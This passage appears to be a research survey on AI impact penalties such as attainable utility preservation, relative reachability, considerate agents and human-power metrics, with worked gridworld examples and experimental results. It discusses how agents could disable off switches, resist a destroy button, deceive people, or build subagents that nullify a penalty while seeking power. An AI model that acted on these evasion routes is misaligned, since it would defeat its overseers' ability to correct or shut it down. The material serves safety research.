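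| Enter A | 9 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 3.33 | 0.10 |
| Enter D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 25.2 | 0.78 |

Suppose the designers mistakenly give the agent a reward of 1 per step in D and 0.8 per step in A. Without a penalty, D is worth 9 and A is worth 7.2, so the agent enters D. With the penalty, D is worth 9 − 0.78λ and A is worth 7.2 − 0.10λ. The agent is penalised only for the move, because staying where it is afterwards counts as doing nothing. It prefers A once λ exceeds about 2.7. Above about 70, it doesn't leave the hub.

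Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works here because the agent's first useful behaviour, when λ drops below 70, is to enter A. It fails if the mistaken goal gives reward only in D. The agent then stays at the hub until λ drops below about 12, when it walks into the dead end.

The right λ also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the agent prefers A only if λ exceeds about 27, because it receives the penalty once but the extra reward in D over a longer future. Dividing by the scale causes this. Without the division, the penalty also grows with γ, and the threshold hardly changes (0.08 at γ = 0.9 and 0.07 at γ = 0.99).

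### Why gains count too

AUP penalises gains in the agent's attainable utility as well as losses. Designers have to be able to correct an agent, even though they shouldn't mind if it becomes better at what they want. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, the agent can raise its attainable utility for almost every goal by hiding or disabling the off switch, since it can't attain anything once shut down. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. Penalising gains is also consistent with Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture.

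This works only if the agent looks ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. It can attain 250 if it disables the switch immediately, and 249 if it does nothing for one step and disables the switch on the next, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. If the agent compares disabling the switch with the shutdown that would follow from continued inaction, the penalty is about 250.

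Krakovna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used inaction from the start as the baseline. Under both measures, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch, while agents also penalised for gains left it alone. They add that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

### How random goals can protect an unknown one

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals in their experiments by giving every state a random reward, without trying to match the right goal. Such goals could still help. Suppose the auxiliary goals in the four-place world are A and B, but the designers want goal C. If the agent enters D, it loses everything it could have attained for A and B, so the penalty divided by the scale is 1. Entering D would also make C unattainable, so the penalty protects C even though it is calculated only from A and B.

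The auxiliary goals don't all have to be good. Three of the four goals give the full penalty for entering D, while goal D gives a penalty of only 0.11. If we draw five goals independently at random from the four, the chance that all of them are goal D is about 1 in 1,000.

Moves that the agent can easily reverse cost little, whatever the auxiliary goals are. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that if an agent can always get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the attainable utilities in the two states differ by at most

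(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1. Between the hub and A, k is 1, so no such goal can gain or lose more than 1. The limit doesn't apply to D.

Now suppose the agent can collapse the path to C without affecting anything else. With A and B as the auxiliary goals, the penalty is 0, although the designers lose all they wanted. Random goals can therefore guard against objective catastrophes but may miss value-specific ones. If the auxiliary set included C, the penalty would reflect this loss, but when there are many possible goals, a small random set will usually leave C out.

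Random goals also fail if they depend on features of the world that have little to do with what people need, or if the agent estimates its attainable utilities badly. They measure what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do.

For more complicated worlds, Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. The penalty for a more ambitious task would then use what the agent has learned about attaining those goals. The agent would avoid breaking vases, making messes and damaging equipment without a separate rule for each. This gives up some generality, because the designers have to guess which abilities will matter.

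### The first tests of AUP

The experiments in *Conservative Agency* used five small grids, each of which tests for a particular fault:

- *Options:* the agent can reach its target faster by pushing a crate into a corner for good.
- *Damage:* a person walks back and forth across the agent's path.
- *Correction:* the agent will be switched off before it finishes unless it disables the switch.
- *Offset:* the agent gets a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and could then put it back.
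- *Interference:* a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent could block it.

In each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary goals at random. The basic AUP agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes to learn what it could attain, then mostly followed the best policy it had found for another 2,000. It got 1 point for completing its task. Turner and colleagues also kept a separate score, hidden from the agent, that subtracted 2 points for the side effect. They also built agents that could simulate the future using a model of the world, and changed one design choice at a time.

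| Agent | Baseline | What the penalty counts | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | Nothing | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Relative reachability | Inaction from the start | Losses | Correction, Offset |
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | None |
| AUP without simulation | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Correction |
| AUP, other baseline | Starting state | Gains and losses | Correction, Interference |
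| AUP, other baseline | Inaction from the start | Gains and losses | Offset |
| AUP, losses only | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Correction |

The failures are mostly what we'd expect from the design choices, and they don't show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. Turner and colleagues thought relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains.

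More surprisingly, AUP needed only five random auxiliary goals. If a random goal carried no information about others, we'd have to draw an enormous number before one happened to penalise the side effect. Turner and colleagues took the small number as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together.

These worlds were tiny, though, with only dozens of states and one possible side effect each. Their design also limited λ. Reaching the target ended the episode, after which the agent could attain nothing for any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, so the net reward was 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished its task.

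### AUP in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test. They thought relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. It can also disturb a pattern just by walking near it, and the damage may spread.

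Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but the green patterns nearby did not affect its reward. They measured side effects by how far the final positions of the green cells differed from what they would have been without the agent.

SafeLife has billions of states, so the agent couldn't learn from a separate random reward for each one. Turner and colleagues let it wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how to attain it, then 3.9 million learning its real task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. (Two of the tasks used a longer or different schedule.)

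| Task | Side effects, compared with the same algorithm without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In two of the four tasks, the learning agent did better with the penalty than without it. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide its learning. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that an agent must give up some reward to avoid side effects, which may still be true of perfect agents.

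They also tried a cruder penalty that grew with the number of cells that differed from the start. In the three tasks where the green cells would have stayed still if left alone, this penalty was closely related to the side-effect score, and it did as well as AUP or better on that score. But the agent earned less reward, partly because it was penalised for moving a crate even when it could easily move the crate back. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent usually wandered about and earned no reward.

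It is less clear why a single auxiliary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues think that destroying patterns makes many goals harder to attain, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But when they replaced the trained network with a random formula, side effects fell by 48 percent in the yellow-cell task and hardly at all in some of the others. The agent also did poorly with more than two auxiliary goals, although more goals had helped in the small grids. If random goals worked only because attainable utilities rise and fall together, adding more should not have hurt. They found that some auxiliary goals were harder for the agent to learn, so poor estimates of how well it could achieve them may explain part of the poor performance.

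The results also varied with the randomly generated levels. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same levels it had trained on. In a wider set of trials on the easiest building task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but the AUP agent caused fewer than the unpenalised agent in every setting. When λ rose well above 0.5, the AUP agent stopped moving.

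### Preparing for the next task

The auxiliary goals in these experiments were arbitrary. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead derived auxiliary goals from a reason to care about side effects: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it.

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" treats every state as equally likely to be the target of the next task. A target that the agent would need N steps to reach is worth γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent's bonus is the average of these values over all targets, multiplied by a number β. It gets the whole bonus when its current task ends, and a fraction 1 − γ of it on each earlier step.

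In the four-place world, this average is 0.92 at the hub, 0.87 in A and 0.2 in D. An agent that wants to keep its bonus therefore avoids the dead end. But it also has a reason to take the sushi from the customer, since some future tasks might involve sushi.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents try to reach the next target, and the first is rewarded only once both have reached it. If the sushi would have disappeared anyway, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the first gains nothing by saving it.

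With staying at the hub as the baseline, the filtered average is still 0.92 at the hub but falls by 0.074 if the agent enters A and by 0.74 if it enters D. Relative reachability gave the same penalties at γ = 0.9, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two methods create the same incentives whenever nothing happens by chance. The new method therefore gives a reason to use the old formula. It also includes a definition of interference, under which an auxiliary reward encourages interference if an agent with no task could gain by departing from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the filtered bonus never encourages interference when nothing happens by chance.

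Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person walks into a room and has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person when they would knock it over, but it also shouldn't break the vase itself when they wouldn't. It has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average over both possibilities. A simulation can replay the same random events without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

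The tests used the sushi, vase and box worlds, and two puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck. An exact version of the filtered bonus produced no interference and no side effects wherever it was feasible to run. Without the filter, the future-task agent always took the sushi. A simple reward for being able to return to the start protected the vase but failed with the box and the coins, because the agent couldn't complete those tasks without doing something irreversible.

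The exact version ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the bonus could handle the puzzle, but less reliably. It averaged 1.04 side effects per episode on that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus, and 0.12 on the vase task, compared with 1. The filter reduced interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent complete its task or, for the network, earn at least 90 percent of the reward, so this time they didn't need a hidden score to set it.

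### Later uses of the agent's own abilities

Recent researchers have combined auxiliary goals with other aims. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its test from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to reach a target on a small grid, where vats may block the way and some may contain a trapped person. It learns how well it could achieve random goals, and receives a penalty when an action lowers these values compared with doing nothing for one step.

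When the vat in the agent's way had nobody inside, only 4 percent of vats were still intact late in training without the penalty, compared with more than 99 percent with it. But when someone was trapped in the vat, an agent without the penalty freed the person 99 percent of the time, because the vat was on the shortest route. An agent with the penalty walked around the vat instead, freeing the person only 0.3 percent of the time.

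Tong and colleagues therefore added a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, which the agent estimates by applying its own learned values to the person's position. The rescue rate rose to more than 99 percent. Their figures give little support for their claim that the full agent avoids unnecessary damage while it rescues people. In the hardest world, 52 percent of vats survived with both the penalty and the rescue reward, compared with 56 percent with the rescue reward alone. The penalty made a clear difference only when nobody needed rescuing. It also counts only losses, which earlier experiments had found to be unsafe when an agent can disable its off switch, but the world Tong and colleagues used has no such switch.

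Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, protects the off switch with a separate aim instead of relying on an impact penalty. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five aims, in order of priority: wait for a person's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, limit its impact, and do its task. The weights on these aims are far enough apart that task reward can't outweigh the safety aims. For example, if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact that designers want to rule out scores 0.1, the weight on impact has to be more than 20 times the weight on the task.

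The impact penalty extends AUP to agents that can't see the full state of the world. The agent estimates the value of each auxiliary goal under its beliefs before and after an action, then averages the absolute changes. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy satisfies the safety aims exactly and then does the task as well as it can within them. If the agent has learned the aims imperfectly, the chance that it violates one is at most a constant times the size of the errors.

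In this one-round version, each auxiliary goal scores a state directly, not by what the agent could attain from it later. With the four goals of the four-place world, entering either A or D changes one of the four scores from 0 to 1, so both moves have a penalty of 0.25, although only entering D is a disaster. We can separate them by adding a fifth score, which is 1 if there is a way back to the hub and 0 if there isn't. The penalty is then 0.2 for entering A and 0.4 for entering D. Nayebi does something similar with a score for whether the off switch works. The proofs don't depend on any particular auxiliary goals, but a designer who uses this version has to know which abilities to include.

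Another approach keeps a single penalty and sets its strength more carefully. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP, allows scoring functions other than attainable utilities, and adjusts λ while the agent is running. This could help because the right λ depends on the task and the agent's patience, as long as the scores reflect the harm.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) limits harm first and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit. It contrasts this with earlier work by Saisubramanian and others, which puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as an allowed loss of performance permits. The order matters most when the task itself is wrong. If the designers' faulty goal gives reward only in D, an agent that puts the task first enters D, even if it would have taken a less harmful route had one existed.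 An agent that first rules out large losses of attainable utility stays at the hub and gets no reward. With AUP's weighted penalty, the agent stays there only if λ is more than about 12.

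## Harm to other agents that these measures miss

An agent that stays at the hub of the four-place world is harmless if it is alone there. Suppose a second agent stands next to it, and the first can permanently trap the second at the hub in one step. Once trapped, the second agent can never reach an outer place, so its attainable utility falls from 9 to 0 for each of the four goals, and its POWER falls from 1 to 0.

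The first agent spends the step at the hub, so it can still attain 8.1 for each goal, the same as if it had done nothing. AUP compares these two values, so the penalty is 0 however large λ is. The penalty would also be 0 if the agent trapped a hundred others. AUP measures only the abilities of the agent it restrains, so it can miss an objective catastrophe, which destroys the abilities of many agents.

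This result depends on the auxiliary goals, which here reward the first agent's position. Suppose one of them instead gave a reward of 1 for every step the *second* agent spends in A, and the second agent was about to move there and stay. The first agent could attain a total reward of 9 for this goal by doing nothing and 0 by setting the trap, so AUP would penalise the trap. But AUP also penalises increases in attainable reward, so with the same goal it would penalise the agent for freeing someone who wanted to go to A and couldn't.

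### Does harming others bring power?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the general problem with Turner. If impact on a person is a change in that person's attainable utility, then an AI has to avoid changing that utility. The penalty is needed only because the AI's goal differs from the person's, so Shah asked why limiting the AI's ability to pursue its own goal should protect the person's ability to pursue a different one.

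Turner replied that AUP isn't supposed to protect people's abilities directly. It relies on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, according to which an AI with no reason to gain power has no reason to ruin things for people.

We can add such a gain to the example by supposing that A has room for only one agent and the second agent is about to move in permanently. If the first agent does nothing, it can attain 0 for goal A, but if it traps the second agent, it can attain 8.1. The other three goals stay at 8.1 either way. The change is 8.1 and the scale is 24.3, so the penalty is now a third of λ.

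The reply therefore assumes that the victims were in the AI's way or had something it could use. Victoria Krakovna doubted this, because many of the disasters people worry about, such as pandemics and accidental nuclear war, don't require anyone to take over the world. She imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape. The virus could kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses.

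Turner also said that the conjecture isn't relevant to SafeLife, the game in which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP. The game has no other agents to take power from. He suggested thinking of the AI as the only means by which people can act on a SafeLife level, so that it preserves their abilities by preserving its own. This works for a remote-controlled robot in a sealed room, but not for the trapped agent, which can act without the first agent's help. Turner said that exactly where the boundary lies is a great question.

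### The subagent problem

Even if an AI always gained power by harming people, it might be able to avoid being penalised for the gain. Turner considered the auxiliary goal of staying switched on, which is a fairly good proxy for power because resources and control help an AI to stay on. But the AI could build a machine that watches its behaviour and steps in whenever it tries to maximise its own survival, limiting its chance of survival to what it was originally. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same while it took as much power as it liked for its real task.

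The researcher Stuart Armstrong described a more general trick. The AI builds a second AI, a *subagent*, which has the same goal and also restricts the first. The penalty applies only to the first AI. Once the subagent ensures that the first AI can attain no more by acting than by doing nothing, the two sides of the comparison are equal and the penalty stays at 0. The subagent can act without restriction. Armstrong traces the problem to an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, which lets it change the quantity that the penalty measures.

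In 2020, Turner revised the penalty to close such loopholes. He reasoned that an AI seeks power so that it can better achieve its own goal, R. The penalty should therefore track its ability to achieve R, since it can't become better at pursuing R while appearing not to. He also left out the reward for the current step, so that the AI could still collect it, and stopped penalising losses, so that it could choose a mild plan over the best one. Lastly, he changed the scale. The AI now maximises

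R(s, a) − λ × max(V∗_R(s′) − V∗_R(s″), 0) / (V∗_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

Here s′ is the state after action a, and s″ is the state after doing nothing. If chance is involved, both values are averages. The denominator is what the AI would give up by waiting one step. If it is 0, the AI does nothing.

If an agent at the hub has A as its own goal, entering A raises its attainable utility from 9 to 10, a gain of 1. Waiting would lower it from 9 to 8.1, a loss of 0.9, so the penalty for entering A is (1/0.9)λ ≈ 1.11λ. This is the largest penalty for any move, even though entering A is the only move that achieves the agent's goal. The agent gets no penalty for walking into D or trapping the second agent, because neither makes it better at achieving A.

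More generally, when reward depends only on the state, the best move for the agent's own goal gets a penalty of λ/γ whenever waiting would be worse for that goal. So a short walk and a step towards taking over the world get the same penalty if each is the best move available. In the example, the agent carries out its plan unchanged if λ is below 8.1, and otherwise stays at the hub.

Krakovna and Shah objected to the revised penalty partly on these grounds. They expected it to produce an AI that either does nothing or simply pursues its goal, depending on λ. Krakovna added that a measure that ignores losses can't prevent side effects even in principle. Such a measure would penalise her laboratory AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

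Turner agreed that the revised version was unsuitable for problems like SafeLife. He had designed it for superintelligent systems, which he thought could get around a penalty based on random goals. He tested it in the small grid where an agent can disable its off switch. The revised agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while the basic version of AUP did so for any λ up to 1. Krakovna thought testing it in one small world was far from sufficient, and wanted to see an AI put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world or doing nothing.

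Shah also questioned the idea behind the formula, that an AI should achieve its goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner compared this to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month but not to increase production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours, or reduce defects by buying different steel. He didn't know which of these would count as increasing capacity. Turner thought these were good questions but still felt that the idea had some merit.

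The revision didn't rule out subagents either. Armstrong supposed that the AI takes N steps to build a subagent, and programs it to hold the AI back for one step if it is finished on time, but to start work immediately if it is finished one step late. Either way, the subagent starts pursuing R at the same moment, so continuing to build is worth the same as pausing, and no gain shows up at any step. Turner accepted this as a remaining problem and credited it to a commenter called Ofer. He didn't think it was fatal, because people had declared AUP doomed before over design choices that turned out to be fixable.

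When he finished the series in 2020, Turner published how confident he was in its main claims. Besides the convergence conjecture and his idealised penalty, he rated these:

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility describes how people feel impacted | 95% |
| Agents that powerful learning algorithms train on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for AI below human level | 65% |
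| For superhuman AI, it is better to penalise gains in the agent's ability to pursue its own goal than in its ability to pursue others | 65% |
| A simple formula exists that would avoid catastrophe | 25% |

He was much more confident in the idea than in anyone's ability to write it down. These figures also predate his warning about treating reward functions as goals.

### Considerate agents

Instead of hoping that an agent's own abilities will reflect other people's, designers can put other people's prospects into its reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, assume that the agent finishes its work before others arrive or start to act. On the step when it finishes, in state s′, it receives

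α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × [sum over V of P(V) × V(s′)]

and on every earlier step it receives α₁ × r₁. Here r₁ is its ordinary reward. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward that someone else can expect from a given state, and P(V) is the probability of that value function. The numbers α₁ and α₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count.

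If the second agent at the hub is equally likely to have any of the four goals, it can expect 9 on average. Leaving it free is then worth 0.9 × 9 × α₂ = 8.1α₂ to the first agent, and leaving it trapped is worth nothing.

Alamdari and colleagues also suggest using the worst case instead of the average, or ignoring improvements on the starting state. Suppose the first agent closes A but doubles the reward at B. The average over the four goals is still 9, so the original formula shows no harm. The worst case drops from 9 to 0, so the agent would face no further penalty for closing the other places too. If improvements don't count, the average drops to 6.75, because the gain at B no longer offsets the loss of A.

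A value function measures what an agent can expect from its actual behaviour, while attainable utility measures the best it could do. If the second agent was never going to leave the hub, the trap removes all its options without lowering its value function. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) describes a version that avoids this problem. It lists skills or tasks that others might want to carry out, and rewards the agent for finishing in a state where they could start them. In the paper's example, a robot cook in a student kitchen should leave some milk for the next person.

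The 2021 tests used a small grid in which agents collect wood and a hammer, fetch a key, and build a box in a locked factory. There is only one key, and the first agent can walk off with it. In one experiment, both agents worked at the same time, and the second followed a fixed routine:

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
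| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and the second gains 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent waits while the second uses the key first. In another experiment, where the agents worked one after the other, a high enough weight made the first agent carry wood and a hammer to the factory for the second, even though the second could have fetched them itself with no more effort.

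An agent that cares about one person can also hurt another. In a third example, Alice has a garden on the shortest route to an exit. If the agent gives Alice a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If it gives her a weight of 10, it gives up 50 units of reward to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer route too.

This method handles absent agents better than AUP does, because the agent doesn't need to know who will come or how many. The probabilities P(V) can represent a forecast of later arrivals, but someone has to supply that forecast, and Alamdari and colleagues don't try to say how to get a realistic one. They also note that people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that the agent may have a reason never to finish if finishing would bring a penalty for the harm it has done. They prove that it will finish if future rewards aren't discounted, every step reduces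 its total reward, and it can always reach an end.

Turner proposed a standard of his own in 2020, which he called *non-obstruction*. Roughly, an AI meets it for a set of goals S if, for each goal in S, people would do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off:

V(on) ≥ V(off) for every goal in S

Trapping someone at the hub fails the standard for all four goals, and closing A fails it for one. Gains for some goals can't offset losses for others. People who apply the standard don't need to know which goal in S is the right one, but they need to predict, for each goal, what would happen with and without the AI. S could include goals that only later generations will have. But a larger S makes the standard harder to satisfy, since almost any useful act makes things slightly worse for some goal.

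### Maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make other people's abilities the AI's whole objective. The AI, which they call a robot, has no separate task. For each person h, it calculates

X = the sum over possible goals g of V(s, g)², and power = log₂ X

V(s, g) is the chance that the person would achieve g, given how people and the robot are likely to behave. Squaring favours reliable control, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. The robot's reward at each step is then

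−(the sum over people of 1/X)^1.1

Heitzig and Potham require every course of events to fulfil at least one goal. In the four-place world we can use five goals, one for each place where a person might end up. Someone at the hub who can reliably reach any of them has X = 5, or 2.32 bits of power, while someone trapped there has X = 1, or 0 bits. If the trapped person is the only person, the robot's reward falls from −0.17 to −1 per step.

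The formula protects the weakest most. With two free people, the reward is −0.37. If the robot traps one of them, it can't get back above −1, even if it gives the other unlimited power. AUP, by contrast, doesn't respond to the trap at all:

| What the first agent does at the hub | AUP penalty | Revised penalty, if its own goal is A | Fall in the second agent's expected reward | Fall in the second agent's power |
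|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters A | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters D | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traps the second agent | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2.32 bits |

The values in the first two columns have not been multiplied by λ. The last two columns show no harm when the first agent enters D, because the second agent doesn't depend on it. If the first agent were an assistant that the second needed to get around, those columns would also show harm from losing it in D.

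Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals, but it does need a list of possible goals, a model of how the world works, and a model of how people would behave with each goal, including their mistakes, habits and expectations of one another. In the paper's only simulation, a locked door separated a person from part of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go.

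The other results in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) are calculations for simple situations. If people make mistakes, the robot will sometimes ask for confirmation before it acts, and the paper gives a formula for how many times. Suppose a person picks the wrong button 10 percent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. The discounted chance that the person gets what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it should ask once.

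In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive a similar measure from explicit principles and leave testing to later work. They also prove that a robot following this measure, if it has a pause button and a destroy button, will in most cases leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. AUP counts gains in the agent's own abilities to discourage this. Heitzig and Potham add that the robot might deceive people about one another's behaviour if the truth would make them less able to achieve their goals. It might also gain more power than they do, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

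Adding a person can lower the robot's reward even when nobody loses anything. If a third free person joins the two at the hub, the reward drops from −0.37 to −0.57. This follows from two of the principles in the 2026 paper. Adding someone with unlimited power must leave the total unchanged, and the total must rise with each person's power. Adding anyone with less than unlimited power therefore lowers the total. A robot that maximised this measure would have a reason to prevent births. If the measure left the dead out of the sum, the robot would also have a reason to cause deaths.

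Designers could avoid this by fixing the list of people in advance and keeping everyone on it, alive or not. They would then have to decide which future people to list, and the dispute between Narveson and Pummer shows how hard that is. The robot would also discount future people's losses. With the simulation's discount factor of 0.99 per step, it would give a loss 500 steps away less than 1 percent of its full weight. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human could cause problems when very many people are involved.

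### Doubts about limiting impact at all

In 2019, Turner asked other researchers why they were pessimistic about impact measures. Paul Christiano thought things were more likely to go wrong gradually than suddenly. He described AI systems making the world change so fast that people lose track of what is happening and have to rely on AI for everything. He asked in what sense this situation involves more impact than the one people intended.

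If 300 systems each reduce people's remaining power by 1 percent, only about 5 percent is left, although no single system has had a large effect. A penalty strict enough to prevent each small step would also prevent much ordinary work. Christiano accepted that low impact would be the right aim if everyone had agreed not to transform the world and feared only doing so by accident, but he didn't expect such an agreement. Heitzig and Potham's measure does better here in principle, because the robot's reward depends on how much power people have, regardless of who took it. The robot would have a reason to reverse the decline, though doing so could itself take a great deal of influence.

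Some useful tasks may also need a large impact, as Turner accepts. To secure a good future by itself, an AI would need enough power to stop dangerous rivals, and AUP would restrict it just as it restricts a badly designed AI. He hoped for more modest help, such as an AI that makes a paperclip factory a bit more efficient and that people can still switch off. His dissertation therefore treats limited impact as a goal while nobody has fully solved alignment.

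Wei Dai pointed out that an AI that is safe only in the sense that it avoids catastrophes might still do a lot of lesser damage during a modest task, such as inventing a better widget. Abram Demski disliked giving people a slider with safety at one end and capability at the other, and then trying to persuade them to keep it near the safe end. Turner himself worried that one developer could undo everyone else's caution by setting the penalty too low or dropping it. A good penalty doesn't remove this risk, because developers choose whether and how to use it.

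Demski also observed that an agent with an impact penalty may still search very hard for whatever scores best, including any gap between the penalty and what its designers meant, as in the subagent example. He preferred *mild optimisation*, which means designing agents that don't push any score to its limit. Such an agent might still cause a disaster through negligence, but he thought this would be easier to deal with.

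*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple settings because they need observable states, while an advanced agent will operate in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe. Krakovna raised a related concern that random auxiliary goals might, in the real world, mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Almost any action also has large effects that nobody can foresee, such as changing which people are later born. If the penalty counts these effects, almost every action has a huge impact, but if it ignores them, an AI could deliberately cause harm through them.

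Turner answers that AUP doesn't require an agent to trace its effects through the world, only to estimate how its own abilities would change, which it can do from its own beliefs. Nayebi's version of the penalty, for agents that can't see the full state, works this way. A goal such as staying switched on also has nothing to do with air molecules. But this defence works only because AUP measures changes in the agent's own abilities. A designer who wants to detect the trapped agent has to give the AI some way of finding out what other agents can do, which makes the observation problem worse.

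Osogami instead proposes to regulate how long agents may act without supervision. If experience shows that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very little risk, an agent may take T actions in a row before someone has to step in. This rule doesn't require anyone to define or observe the state of the world, but it assumes that developers have already removed any action that is harmful by itself. Trapping the second agent takes a single action, so developers would have to think of that action beforehand.
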